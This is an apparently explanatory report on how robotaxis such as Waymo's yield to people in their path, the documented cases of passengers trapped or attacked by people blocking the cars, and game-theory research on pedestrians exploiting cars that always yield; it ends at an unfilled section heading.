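# How far robotaxis and other deployed machines should yield to people who block them

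## How a driverless taxi decides to stop, and who can make it stop

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. Passengers order one through a phone app. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla has run a service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility are also developing or running automated vehicles. These cars stop when a person stands in the way, and no city would want them on its streets otherwise. But this also lets anyone on foot hold a car and its passengers in place, which raises the question of how far the car should keep yielding when someone uses this against the passengers.

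Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2, 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. The most detailed ridership figures come from California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers there. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses them to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. As of December 3, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles and were adding 4 million each week, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf, 2026). The weekly figure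 is probably too low, since Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave the same one in February, when the fleet had 3,000 cars.

Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California mileage in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. A person who blocks a car delays the company and may leave it with a cleaning bill. If the car has a passenger, the person blocking it also decides where that passenger spends the next few minutes.

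### From sensors to brakes

The driving software runs in a loop many times a second, starting with perception. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and microphones that locate sirens. Waymo says this equipment has a range of three football fields, day or night, in the passenger safety plan attached to its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with the California commission. Software merges the signals into a three-dimensional model of the scene and sorts the contents into classes such as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, traffic light and construction cone.

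The software then predicts where each thing that moves, or might move, could be over the next few seconds, and how likely each path is. A woman on the curb facing the road may step out or stay where she is, and the car has to allow for both. To plan its response, the software generates possible paths for the car, discards those that break a traffic rule or pass too close to where somebody may be, and picks among the rest for safety, progress and comfort. Engineers call noticing something and reacting to it "object and event detection and response", and Waymo's safety report (2020) covers it under that heading.

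Such a system needs no special command to stop for a person. If every possible path runs too near somebody, the best remaining plan is to stay put. If a man leans on the hood for five minutes, the loop produces the same plan each time it runs, and the car stays stopped until he moves, another path opens up, or somebody changes the planner's rules.

Driverless cars commonly have a separate collision-avoidance layer underneath the planner. It monitors the space close to the car and brakes if the car is about to hit something, regardless of the planner's instructions. Engineers keep it independent so that a mistake in the main software does not carry over into the last safeguard. A planner could in principle take account of why somebody is standing in the road, but an emergency brake reacts only to distance and closing speed. A designer who wanted a car to nudge its way past an attacker would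 therefore have to change this layer too, which would weaken the protection it gives everyone else in front of the car.

### When the car cannot go on

A driverless taxi may have to stop even when nothing blocks the road, for example because a sensor fails or snow covers the lane markings. It should then reach what driving-automation standards call a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, the engineering body whose document J3016 supplies the field's vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. California's regulation defines it as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when, among other things, the automated system fails. The car usually looks for a place to pull over. Waymo's software considers open curb space, other road users, parking law and the type of road, much as it does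 for an ordinary drop-off. A car that cannot reach the curb may have to stop in its lane.

SAE's definition measures risk by the chance of a crash, so a stationary car usually counts as safe. The definition doesn't account for a passenger whom someone outside wants to hurt, and for that passenger standing still may be the worst option.

A Waymo car also stops, or stays stopped, when its system detects that someone has manipulated the external sensors. It waits until it is safe to proceed, and rider support receives an alert. Waymo's description of this response is mainly about misbehaving riders, but a bystander who throws a jacket over a lidar unit blocks the sensor just as a rider would. A lost data connection can have a similar effect. Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. In letters to his office, Motional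 said that if the link drops, its car moves to or keeps a safe position and comes to a controlled stop, and Nuro said its car brings itself to what the company calls a safe state.

All these stops look alike from the sidewalk, but they end differently. A car that has only given way to a pedestrian drives on when the pedestrian leaves. After other stops, the car may resume by itself, or, as Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it manually.

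### What staff at a distance can do

Waymo's remote assistance staff help the car, while other remote staff help the passenger. When the software encounters something ambiguous, such as an odd row of cones at a construction site, it sends an assistant a query. The assistant looks at live pictures from the exterior cameras and the car's 3D model of the scene, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers, for example, that the cones close the left lane. In harder cases, the assistant draws a suggested path, which the software checks against current sensor data and can reject. Waymo gave the senator an example in which the car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

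Assistants do not watch over particular cars. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for the fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo reports a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

Waymo and its critics disagree about whether its remote assistants count as drivers. Waymo says they only give advice. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, answers that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) supports the critics on one point, citing a federal finding that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. Remote advice can therefore determine what a car does, and the software does not catch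 every mistake in it. For a passenger whose car is hemmed in, however, it matters less whether assistants are called drivers than that they have no accelerator. The closest equivalent is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car at 2 mph off a fast road and onto the shoulder, and as of February nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla gives its staff more control. They can nudge a car forward or back a short distance, and lock or unlock its doors. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a field crew. In its letter, Tesla does not explain what staff should do if a hostile person is standing at the bumper. In at least one such case, Waymo's staff refused to direct the car away.

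In March, the senator's office complained that all seven companies had declined to say how often their cars need this help. California's data have since provided part of the answer for Waymo. Its cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides, by Hubbard's count. The total includes stops for any cause, and roadworks and double-parked trucks presumably account for far more of them than hostile people do.

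Passengers can reach rider support at any hour by phone, chat or a button on the car's screen. Waymo says agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. An agent can talk to the passenger, call 911 and pass the matter to a senior event response team, but any help sent to the car takes time to arrive. Remote staff can also sound the horn or play a recorded message through the outside speakers. One recording asks people to back up because the car needs more space, and another warns, "Stop. Authorities are on their way."

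### What a passenger can do

The screen inside a Waymo lets the rider start the trip, call support, lock the doors or ask the car to pull over. Riders can also change the destination, dial 911 from the app and, if the situation outside is unsafe, honk or flag an urgent need for help. They can open a door and get out, but they cannot drive. Waymo tells them to leave the steering wheel and pedals alone, and *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, notes that the software would not let them take over anyway. If a ride stops unexpectedly, Waymo advises riders on its help page to stay in the car with the seat belt fastened.

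That is good advice after a breakdown on a busy road. A passenger in a blocked car, though, has no control that bypasses the planner. Entering a new destination changes the route but doesn't get the car past the man standing in front of it.

### Who can cause a stop

The operator can stop a car by ending its trip, and can route the rest of the fleet away from a street. A passenger can press a button to make the car pull over. Police and fire officers can close a road, direct traffic by hand, or contact the company using a code on the car's window. Waymo's event response staff can then switch the car to manual mode so that an officer can drive it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a case in which an officer drove the car at the scene of a shooting. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles.

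The operator and the passenger send their requests through accounts and logged systems, so the company knows roughly who is asking. A bystander, meaning someone nearby who is neither operator, passenger nor official, can stop the car just by standing in the road. So can a hostile interferer, a person who wants the car stopped in order to harm, rob, harass or delay the people who depend on it. The car's sensors register a pedestrian in both cases.

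Yielding, or deference, is stopping, waiting or giving way because a person is in the way or asks for it. Interference is anything a person does that stops or redirects a machine, whether with the body, an object, a signal, a command or a button. The term implies no blame, and it covers a firefighter's raised hand as well as a passenger's tap on the screen. Obstruction is physical interference, such as standing in the path, holding the vehicle or covering its sensors. Exploitability is how much a person can gain by making a machine yield when there is no good reason for it to. It depends on the circumstances as well as the software. For example, a robber can gain much more by stopping a car with a passenger inside on a deserted street at 2 a.m. than by stopping an identical but empty car outside a police station.

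### Two ways to get it wrong

If a car moves when it should have yielded to a person in front of it, it may injure someone, such as a child crouching for a ball or a man who has collapsed. But if it yields when it should have left, it may leave its passenger exposed to an attacker.

Suppose a hypothetical rule lets a blocked car creep forward after a person has stood in front of it for thirty seconds. Shortening the wait to five seconds would free a trapped passenger sooner, but the car would also creep toward people who are slow, confused or hurt. Extending it to five minutes would make those people safer, but an attacker could hold the car for that long. More generally, let *r* be the car's estimate of the chance that moving off will injure someone, and let the car move only when *r* is below a threshold *t*. Raising *t* makes the car leave more often, both when it should and when it should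 not, and lowering *t* makes it stay more often, again both rightly and wrongly. Changing *t* cannot reduce both errors at once, because it changes how much evidence the car requires without giving it any more.

Better evidence about why someone is blocking the car would help, because the car could then treat a robber differently from a man having a seizure. But even if the man is certainly hostile and staying is dangerous, driving forward would still injure him, and someone would have to decide whether the passenger's escape justifies that. A more complete remedy is for the car to reverse or turn around if the road behind is clear, so that it can leave without driving at the person in front. A route that passes close to nobody is called an escape path. Waymo's cars can already make a multi-point turn to get away from an emergency scene. However, two people can block the escape path by standing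 at opposite ends of the car, as can one person and a line of traffic, and the car must then either stay or move toward whoever is in its way.

Operators have set their cars to strongly favor staying stopped when someone blocks them. They have good reasons for this, and it also helps their safety statistics. Waymo's main safety claim is that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That figure can include a crash caused by a car moving when it should have yielded, but it leaves out a passenger trapped by a stranger for six minutes, because there was no crash. Finding out how often that happens means piecing together police reports and passengers' accounts.

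## What has happened to robotaxis and their passengers

Most of the recorded cases come from San Francisco, where driverless cars have been on the streets since about 2022. People stopped them with traffic cones, their own bodies, a phone app, or whatever would cover a sensor, none of which took technical skill. Some incidents delayed an empty car for a few minutes. In the worst confirmed case, two men spent about ten minutes smashing the windows of a car with a passenger in the front seat.

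### Cones and other objects

Coning is disabling a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood, or trapping it by placing cones around it. The practice spread in San Francisco in the summer of 2023, when state regulators were about to vote on letting Waymo and its General Motors-owned rival, Cruise, sell rides across the city. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against all cars, coned both companies' vehicles at night in protest.

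A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed four members of the group on Saturday, July 8. They set out by bicycle with traffic cones at about 9:30 p.m., stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street, stopped another Cruise at 10:40, and quit at 11. They said company crews could reach a stopped car in as little as ten minutes. On their best night that week, they had stopped about ten vehicles. According to company figures in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR story from that August, Waymo then had about 100 cars out at any time and Cruise had 300 at night. A few cyclists with scavenged cones could therefore stop roughly one in forty of the city's driverless cars in an evening.

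A car with a cone on its hood flashed orange lights along its sides and did not move until someone removed the cone. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the activists misunderstood how the cars operate, but neither company answered when NPR asked why a cone could disable its cars. The software may treat a cone at close range as a closed road, or it may register an object on the hood as tampering with the sensors.

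The group tried to cone only empty cars, and it avoided any car at a bus stop or in the middle of an intersection. But the windows were dark, and on one attempt the Waymo had a woman inside, who swore at them. After that, members agreed to call "clear" once they were sure nobody was aboard. Passengers were relying on the activists' goodwill, because a cone stops an occupied car just as well as an empty one.

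In Denver, where Waymo opened a limited service in September 2026, one man repeatedly pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo to stop it, sets orange cones around it, throws eggs at it and leaves. He had done this at least 30 times by late November, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports seven episodes in October alone and a total cost to Waymo of roughly $2,000. That is less than $70 an episode if the total covers all 30, or nearly $290 if it covers only October's seven.

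The man's motive is unknown, though the Corolla's registered owner is a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. Prosecutors had not charged him when Tangermann wrote. Tangermann mentions no trapped passengers and does not say how long the cars were stopped. The man repeated the same trick more than 30 times, which suggests that neither the software nor the remote staff had a way to counter it.

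Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for pranks, obstructed Waymos without using any object. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) describes how he got 50 people to order Waymos to one dead-end street at the same moment. The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Each request came from a customer entitled to make it, so no single car had any sign that something was wrong.

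### People in the road

Human drivers brake for people too. At 3 a.m. on July 5, 2022, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, ran out in front of a Waymo that still had a safety driver aboard. The driver took over and stopped without hitting the pedestrian, who then jumped on the hood and punctured the windshield, according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*. Unlike a robotaxi, a human driver who has stopped can back up, swerve around the attacker or, as a last resort, push forward.

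The best-known case since then involves a passenger who gave her name publicly as Amina V. At the end of September 2024, she was riding in the front passenger seat of a Waymo. While the car waited at a red light on Mission Street, a man stood in front of it, left, and came back with a second man. The two blocked the car and demanded her phone number while she filmed them and asked them to move. She told KQED that this lasted a few minutes, during which the car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly.

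The car did not start again when the men left. Amina pressed the support button, the agent asked whether she was all right and whether she wanted the police, and the car then drove on. The agent also told her that staff had seen the men through the car's cameras, according to her account in The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted with a new form*. Waymo called again before she arrived and later gave her a free ride. The staff were attentive throughout, but the men still blocked the car until they chose to leave.

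Later attackers targeted the car as well as its passenger. The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that on the afternoon of August 11, 2025, a man walked up to an occupied Waymo at Fifth and Harrison streets, yelled incoherently, stomped on the windshield about five times, and then jumped on it with both feet until it caved in. Prosecutors charged him with felony vandalism over this and three other incidents.

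Doug Fulop's case is the clearest account of what remote staff will and will not do. In January 2026, he and two other passengers were riding home in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. According to The Star, the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. They called 911 and Waymo, whose support agent said that the company would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked.

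Fulop doubted this. He thought the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of moving between them, but getting out to run seemed worse. After about six minutes, people on the street began to cheer the attacker on, which distracted him. He wandered far enough from the car for it to drive off, and the police arrived shortly afterwards. Waymo says its staff stayed on the phone with the passengers throughout. The *New York Times* reporter who first told the story also reviewed a police report that supported Fulop's account.

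On May 9, 2026, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco's Marina District. *Incident 1599* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes one man holding the car's bumper and both men smashing windows and climbing on the car. Watson asked remote support to move the car, but they declined. He reported a possible cut from the glass, said he had feared for his life, and sought therapy afterwards.

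Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes, the windshield shattered in front of Watson, and he could not sound the horn. Riders can now honk, but in May Watson may not have had that control or may not have found it. Both accounts draw on the same *San Francisco Chronicle* story, so they do not corroborate each other.

Harassers can also exploit a car that keeps moving. On a Saturday night in November 2024, a carload of young men followed a Waymo carrying a rider named Stephanie and her sister through San Francisco, honking and shouting at them. Stephanie told The Washington Post that she did not know how to change the car's course, so it kept driving toward her home with the men behind it. She called 911, but the dispatcher said that police could not send a car to a moving vehicle. The men gave up when the sisters were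 a minute from Stephanie's house. Waymo confirmed the incident. A human driver could have headed for a police station or a busy street. Stephanie could have done the same by entering a new destination, but she would have had to know this and remember it while frightened.

Some people who hold up a robotaxi are not targeting the passenger. In Golden Gate Park, a few laughing cyclists delayed a *Washington Post* reporter's Waymo by weaving in and out of its lane. Another rider, Madelline, was in a Waymo at about 2 a.m. when two drivers ahead of her blocked an intersection, yelled at each other and threw things. Her car waited for the road to clear. Nobody was threatening her, but she was stuck near a fight, and she thought a human driver would have turned onto another street.

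### Covered sensors and crowds

On February 3, 2024, a few minutes after Robert Moreno and his husband set off in a Waymo in San Francisco, a man tried to cover the car's sensors. "Some panic set in," Moreno said in *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024). The car had already stopped, and covering the sensors effectively disabled it. Covered sensors can be worse for a passenger than a person standing in the road, because the car may still be unable to leave after the attacker has gone.

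A stationary car is an easy target for graffiti writers, as it might be for a robber. In a video posted on September 24, 2024, a man sits with his dog in a stopped Waymo while taggers draw on the outside with paint pens. Another video from that year shows three women screaming as a group spray-paints their car. In a third incident, according to a bystander's account in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo until the women riding in it got out. The car then locked the women out, leaving them on the street with the men who had frightened them.

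On February 10, 2024, a week after Moreno's ride, a crowd destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown during Lunar New Year celebrations. People surrounded the car on Jackson Street, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) includes a video of onlookers cheering as someone attacks the glass with a skateboard. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* reports that the trouble began just before 9 p.m. and that firefighters reached the burning car at 9:03.

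The Chinatown car was empty and nobody was hurt, so the case provides little evidence of how often passengers are in danger. But it does count against the advice to stay inside with the doors locked. That advice makes sense only if the cabin is safer than the street, and a passenger in this car would have had only a few minutes to get out into the crowd.

### Robbery

Robbery is the hostile use that people seem to fear most, but there is little evidence of it. The closest to a documented attempt happened in Los Angeles to Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author and speaker. Five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo and forced it to stop, then banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. After about five minutes they gave up and rode away. The Star's text, from March 2026, gives the date only as "May", which must mean May 2025 at the latest. Sorman-Nilsson, the only source for the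 story, called the men thieves, but they took nothing.

In the other case, late one night in October 2024, a Waymo carrying a tech worker named Elliot was waiting at a red light when a man came up to the passenger side, tried the handle and knocked on the window. Elliot yelled at him to go away. The man took out what looked like a knife, waved it briefly, shrugged and walked off before Elliot could call anyone. Gazetteer SF places the incident at Market and Sanchez streets, based on a Reddit video that appears to show it. Elliot filed a police report a few days later, and the San Francisco police confirmed the incident to The Washington Post. Neither outlet mentions a demand for money.

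Gazetteer SF looked at the time for reports of a robotaxi passenger being robbed or violently assaulted and found none. In June 2026, *拦车抢劫还能这么干？*, by the Chinese technology account 热点科技 (2026), retold a post by someone who claimed to have been inside a Waymo in San Francisco when a gang stopped and robbed it. The poster described smashed front windows and three punches, and said Waymo had offered five free rides in compensation. No police statement or local news report appears to confirm any of this. The post could be a garbled version of Watson's ride four weeks earlier, although accounts of that attack mention neither punches nor theft.

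As of December 2026, there is no confirmed case of anyone completing a robbery of a robotaxi passenger. This is limited reassurance, because a robber could combine methods that attackers have already used. Sorman-Nilsson's attackers had five minutes with a car that could not leave, but the locked doors and unbroken glass kept them out. Watson's attackers did break the glass, though nothing suggests that they wanted to rob him.

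### What Waymo does during an attack

Waymo's staff seem to have followed the same rule with Fulop in January 2026 and Watson in May: they will not direct a car to move while somebody is close to it. As the agent described it to Fulop, the rule depends only on where the person is standing, so it applies equally to someone asking for directions and someone breaking a window.

Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, told The Washington Post that support agents stay on the line with riders and work with the police as appropriate. The agents can change the destination at a rider's request, but they cannot choose the route.

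In effect, this means waiting until the attacker loses interest or the police come. The attackers of Amina, Fulop and Sorman-Nilsson all lost interest first. In Fulop's case the police arrived only after the car was free, and in Stephanie's the dispatcher would not send anyone. A passenger in a stopped car can at least give the police an address, but the person outside can continue the attack until they arrive.

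Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who disputes Waymo's account of its remote staff, thinks the company has replaced only half of what a driver does. "Human drivers don't just drive," he told Gazetteer SF. He said they are also the captain, responsible for whatever happens to the ship, and asked who the captain is when a computer can only navigate traffic. Nobody filled that role in Fulop's case, because the software could not recognize an attack, the support agent understood the attack but would not move the car, and the passengers had no controls.

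Koopman slightly overrates human drivers in his comparison. Some would panic or leave the passenger behind. A driver can also be robbed, or make matters worse by arguing.

### What the passengers concluded

The passengers disagree about whether they would have been better off with a driver. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Elliot wished that someone could have "slammed on the gas". Stephanie had chosen Waymo to avoid getting into a car with a strange man. After the chase, she said she would feel safe taking it by day but might be safer at night with someone else in the car.

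Others came to the opposite conclusion. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe behind the locked doors and was glad the exterior cameras were recording the men. He thought a driver might have escalated the confrontation or made him hand over his wallet. Madelline still prefers Waymo to Uber and Lyft, whose drivers sometimes make her uncomfortable. Amina said she might ride again. The Star quotes an Amina Green, apparently the same person, who felt like "a sitting duck" in the blocked car but still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where some of her drivers had watched YouTube at the wheel.

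These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Fulop and Elliot were thinking about the minutes of the attack, when a driver could have driven them away. Amina and Madelline were thinking about all their rides, on most of which the only stranger near them would have been a driver. A robotaxi could be safer over a year of trips and still be worse on the one trip that goes wrong. Which matters more depends on how often trips go wrong, and the evidence on that is poor.

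### How often it happens

Waymo has called such incidents "exceedingly rare", "extremely rare" and, after the attack on Fulop, a "rare occurrence". When it made the first of these statements, in October 2024, it added that it was giving about 100,000 rides a week. It did not give the number of incidents with any of the three statements.

Press coverage is an unreliable guide to these incidents because it depends more on the video than on the harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 854* links to eight press reports about Amina, who was not touched, while the entry for Watson, who sat through ten minutes of breaking glass, links to one. A reader who relied on headlines would overestimate the share of incidents that make good video.

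The same bias hides other cases altogether. Stephanie's chase was unknown to the public until a reporter spoke to her. Watson's story appeared ten weeks after the attack. Passengers who were too frightened to film, or who complained only to customer support, leave no public trace. Most known cases come from San Francisco. People there may attack robotaxis more often, or the city may have had more rides and more reporters interested in robotaxis.

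Official records have the same gaps. San Francisco police classified the attack on Watson as "malicious mischief", an offense against property, so a search of police statistics for assaults on robotaxi passengers would miss it. In Denver, the district attorney's office said it didn't believe the cone-and-egg episodes it had seen were crimes, because they caused no damage. Crash reports cover even minor possible collisions. The California DMV has a public report from July 2024, with the date and time, about a cyclist who put a hand on a stationary Waymo, dropped the bicycle and fell over. But if two men hold a passenger for several minutes without a crash, there need not be any public record of it.

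Emergency services in Austin, Texas, received so many calls about passengers asleep in robotaxis that they named them "sleepers" and recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. No public agency or company appears to publish a similar count of passengers trapped or attacked by other people. Waymo could probably compile one from its camera footage, support calls and sensor-tampering alerts. California's count of remote assistance stops doesn't help, because it does not separate them by cause.

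The number of rides is public. Waymo had sold more than 10 million by late May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and it gave 15 million in 2025 alone. Two of the attacks on passengers described above, the one on Sorman-Nilsson and the one at Fifth and Harrison, probably happened that year. That would be one attack per 7.5 million rides, but the true rate is certainly higher, because this count includes only attacks that reached a newspaper or a prosecutor.

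As an illustration, if the true number were a hundred times higher, there would be one attack per 75,000 rides. Someone who took two Waymo rides a week would expect to wait about 700 years for an attack, and could fairly call it rare. But at the current rate of about 357,000 rides a week in California, there would still be nearly five attacks a week in the state. Waymo's statements and the passengers' alarm are both consistent with figures like these, so neither establishes the real rate. There is also no comparable figure for taxis with drivers. Such a figure would have to include passengers harassed or assaulted by their drivers.

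Koopman called passenger safety "a scaling issue" in 2024, one that would arise as fleets grew from 100 cars to 1,000 and then 10,000. Waymo now has about 4,000. If the rate of attacks per ride stays constant, the total will grow with the fleet. The rate may also rise, because every widely shared video of a trapped passenger shows viewers how easy it is to stop the car.

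## Why a car that always yields can be exploited

The main argument that cautious cars invite people to step in front of them comes from *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016; full paper in print 2018), which describes an encounter at a crosswalk as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver both want the next few yards of road. Each prefers that the other yield, but the worst outcome for both is that neither yields.

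### The crossing game

On most streets pedestrians yield to cars, even where the law gives pedestrians priority. Few drivers want to hit anyone, but any driver may be drunk or looking at a phone, and the pedestrian has more to lose. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* describes pedestrians as weighing the time saved by crossing now against the chance of injury or death.

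Suppose, for illustration, that whoever waits loses 10 seconds, and that a collision is as bad for either side as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. A pedestrian would lose more than the car's owner, but the argument doesn't depend on that. In each cell, the pedestrian's result comes first and the car's second.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −10 | −10,000,000, −10,000,000 |
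| **Pedestrian waits** | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |

In two of these cells, neither side would gain by changing only its own choice: the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let *p* be the chance that the car will not yield. The pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting and an average of *p* × 10 million seconds by crossing, so crossing is better whenever *p* is below one in a million. More generally, the pedestrian crosses when *B* > *p* × *C*, where *B* is the value of the time saved and *C* is the harm of being hit.

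If human drivers fail to yield once in 100,000 times, the expected loss from crossing is 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car always yields, *p* is zero and so is the expected loss. The pedestrian then crosses in front of every such car, even to save one second. Millard-Ball writes in *Dear Reader* that "pedestrians are much better at playing chicken than computers," but they don't have to be reckless or hostile to take advantage of a car that always yields.

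The argument assumes that the car has enough room to brake, so it doesn't cover stepping out from behind a parked van, which is as dangerous as ever. It also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, notes that Volvo planned to leave the cars in its pilot program unmarked, which would keep pedestrians unsure which ones were driverless. With the numbers above, a pedestrian who couldn't tell the cars apart would keep waiting until more than 90% of them were driverless. Waymo's cars are easy to recognize by their roof sensors, so pedestrians in San Francisco can already treat them differently from other traffic.

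The table also counts only time and injury. A fine for jaywalking, embarrassment or ordinary politeness would make people less inclined to cross. Millard-Ball told The Register in *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) that some people would let the cars through while others asserted their legal rights. "Exploit" may be the wrong word for the second group. Someone who steps into a crosswalk with the right of way, and whom human drivers used to intimidate into waiting, has good reason to expect the car to yield. Much of what the model predicts is pedestrians regaining the use of a right they already had by law.

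Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three outcomes Millard-Ball considered possible. Pedestrians might take over city centers, with cars dropping passengers at the edge. Governments might respond with fences and jaywalking tickets. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver has an advantage at the crosswalk that a cautious machine lacks.

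### The freezing robot problem

If a car loses 10 seconds each time it yields to a pedestrian, it will never move on a street where somebody steps out every 10 seconds. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem: a machine in a shared space makes little or no progress because its safety rules make it stop for everyone nearby. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) argues that people would learn to push in front of a car that always yields, and would eventually do so at every encounter.

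In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian decides only once. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by introducing a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same point at right angles and can react to each other on the way. The model divides their paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Each loses some time every turn, and a collision is far worse for both. Neither can steer around the other, stop completely or signal except by speed.

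The solution works backward from the end. Suppose both players are three squares from the crossing point, and that they collide if each is on the point or one square short of it at the same time. If both go fast, they collide at once. If both go slow, each is two squares away and they will collide on the next turn whatever they do. They get past safely only by choosing differently, and neither knows what the other will choose. In equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone, each goes fast or slow with nearly equal probability.

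That result gives the value of being three squares away. The value of being four squares away comes from another small game, whose payoffs are the values of the positions that could follow, and so on back to the start. Far from the crossing point, the chance of yielding on any one turn is small because the two can still settle who goes first on a later turn. The chance rises toward one half as they get closer. As soon as one slows and the other does not, the contest is over and the faster one goes first.

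By the last square, either the car or the pedestrian has almost certainly yielded, but there is still a small chance that neither has. That chance gives pedestrians a reason to wait, which lets the car move. In the crossing game above, if the car kept going two times in a million, a pedestrian who stepped out would lose the equivalent of 20 seconds on average. Waiting loses only 10 seconds, so a pedestrian who believed this would wait. The car would still hit two of every million people who stepped out anyway.

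### Threats that stop short of a collision

Few people would accept a car designed to hit somebody occasionally. Camara and Fox call it undesirable and unethical, and point out that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated by the programmers, which would bring it closer to murder than to manslaughter. The threat also can't deter some of the people it endangers, such as a toddler or a man who has just collapsed in the road, because they can't weigh the risk of being hit.

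They reply that the equations work with any penalty for crossing in front of the car, not only a collision, and that a small penalty imposed often can deter people as well as a terrible one imposed rarely. They suggest discomfort, which injures nobody. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones: intimate up to 0.45 meters, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.6 and public beyond that. People dislike having strangers, or machines, come too near. Suppose a pedestrian would give up 20 seconds to avoid a car rolling up uncomfortably close, and the car does this six times out of ten. Crossing then carries an average penalty equivalent to 12 seconds, more than the 10 seconds lost by waiting.

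Camara and Fox also calculate where such pressure could apply. If the pedestrian is very close, the car can no longer brake in time, and if the pedestrian is far away, they can get clear unaided. At distances in between, the car can stop but the pedestrian cannot escape, so the pedestrian has to trust the car to stop. When they set the car's speed to a walking pace, the size of this middle zone matched that of Hall's social zone to within 4%. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) reaches a related result by adding a term for the pedestrian's unease to a crossing game. When unease is slight, the game has an equilibrium in which the pedestrian sometimes crosses. As unease grows, that equilibrium disappears, leaving only one in which the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits.

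Other small penalties are possible. Drivers already shame people with the horn, and Camara and Fox mention water jets, which the Chinese province of Hubei has reportedly used on jaywalkers. They consider the legal status of such penalties unclear, because engineers almost never build civilian systems to make the public worse off on purpose. The closest comparison they find is the 2014 controversy over a Facebook experiment that showed some users sad news without their consent. The UK Law Commission considered Sequential Chicken in 2019 while reviewing the law on automated vehicles.

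A close approach may also lose its effect in practice. It frightens people partly because the car might not stop, and if they learn that the car always does, they may come to see the approach as a bluff. It would then frighten only the wrong people, those who know least about the cars or are least able to move out of the way.

### A test with a real vehicle

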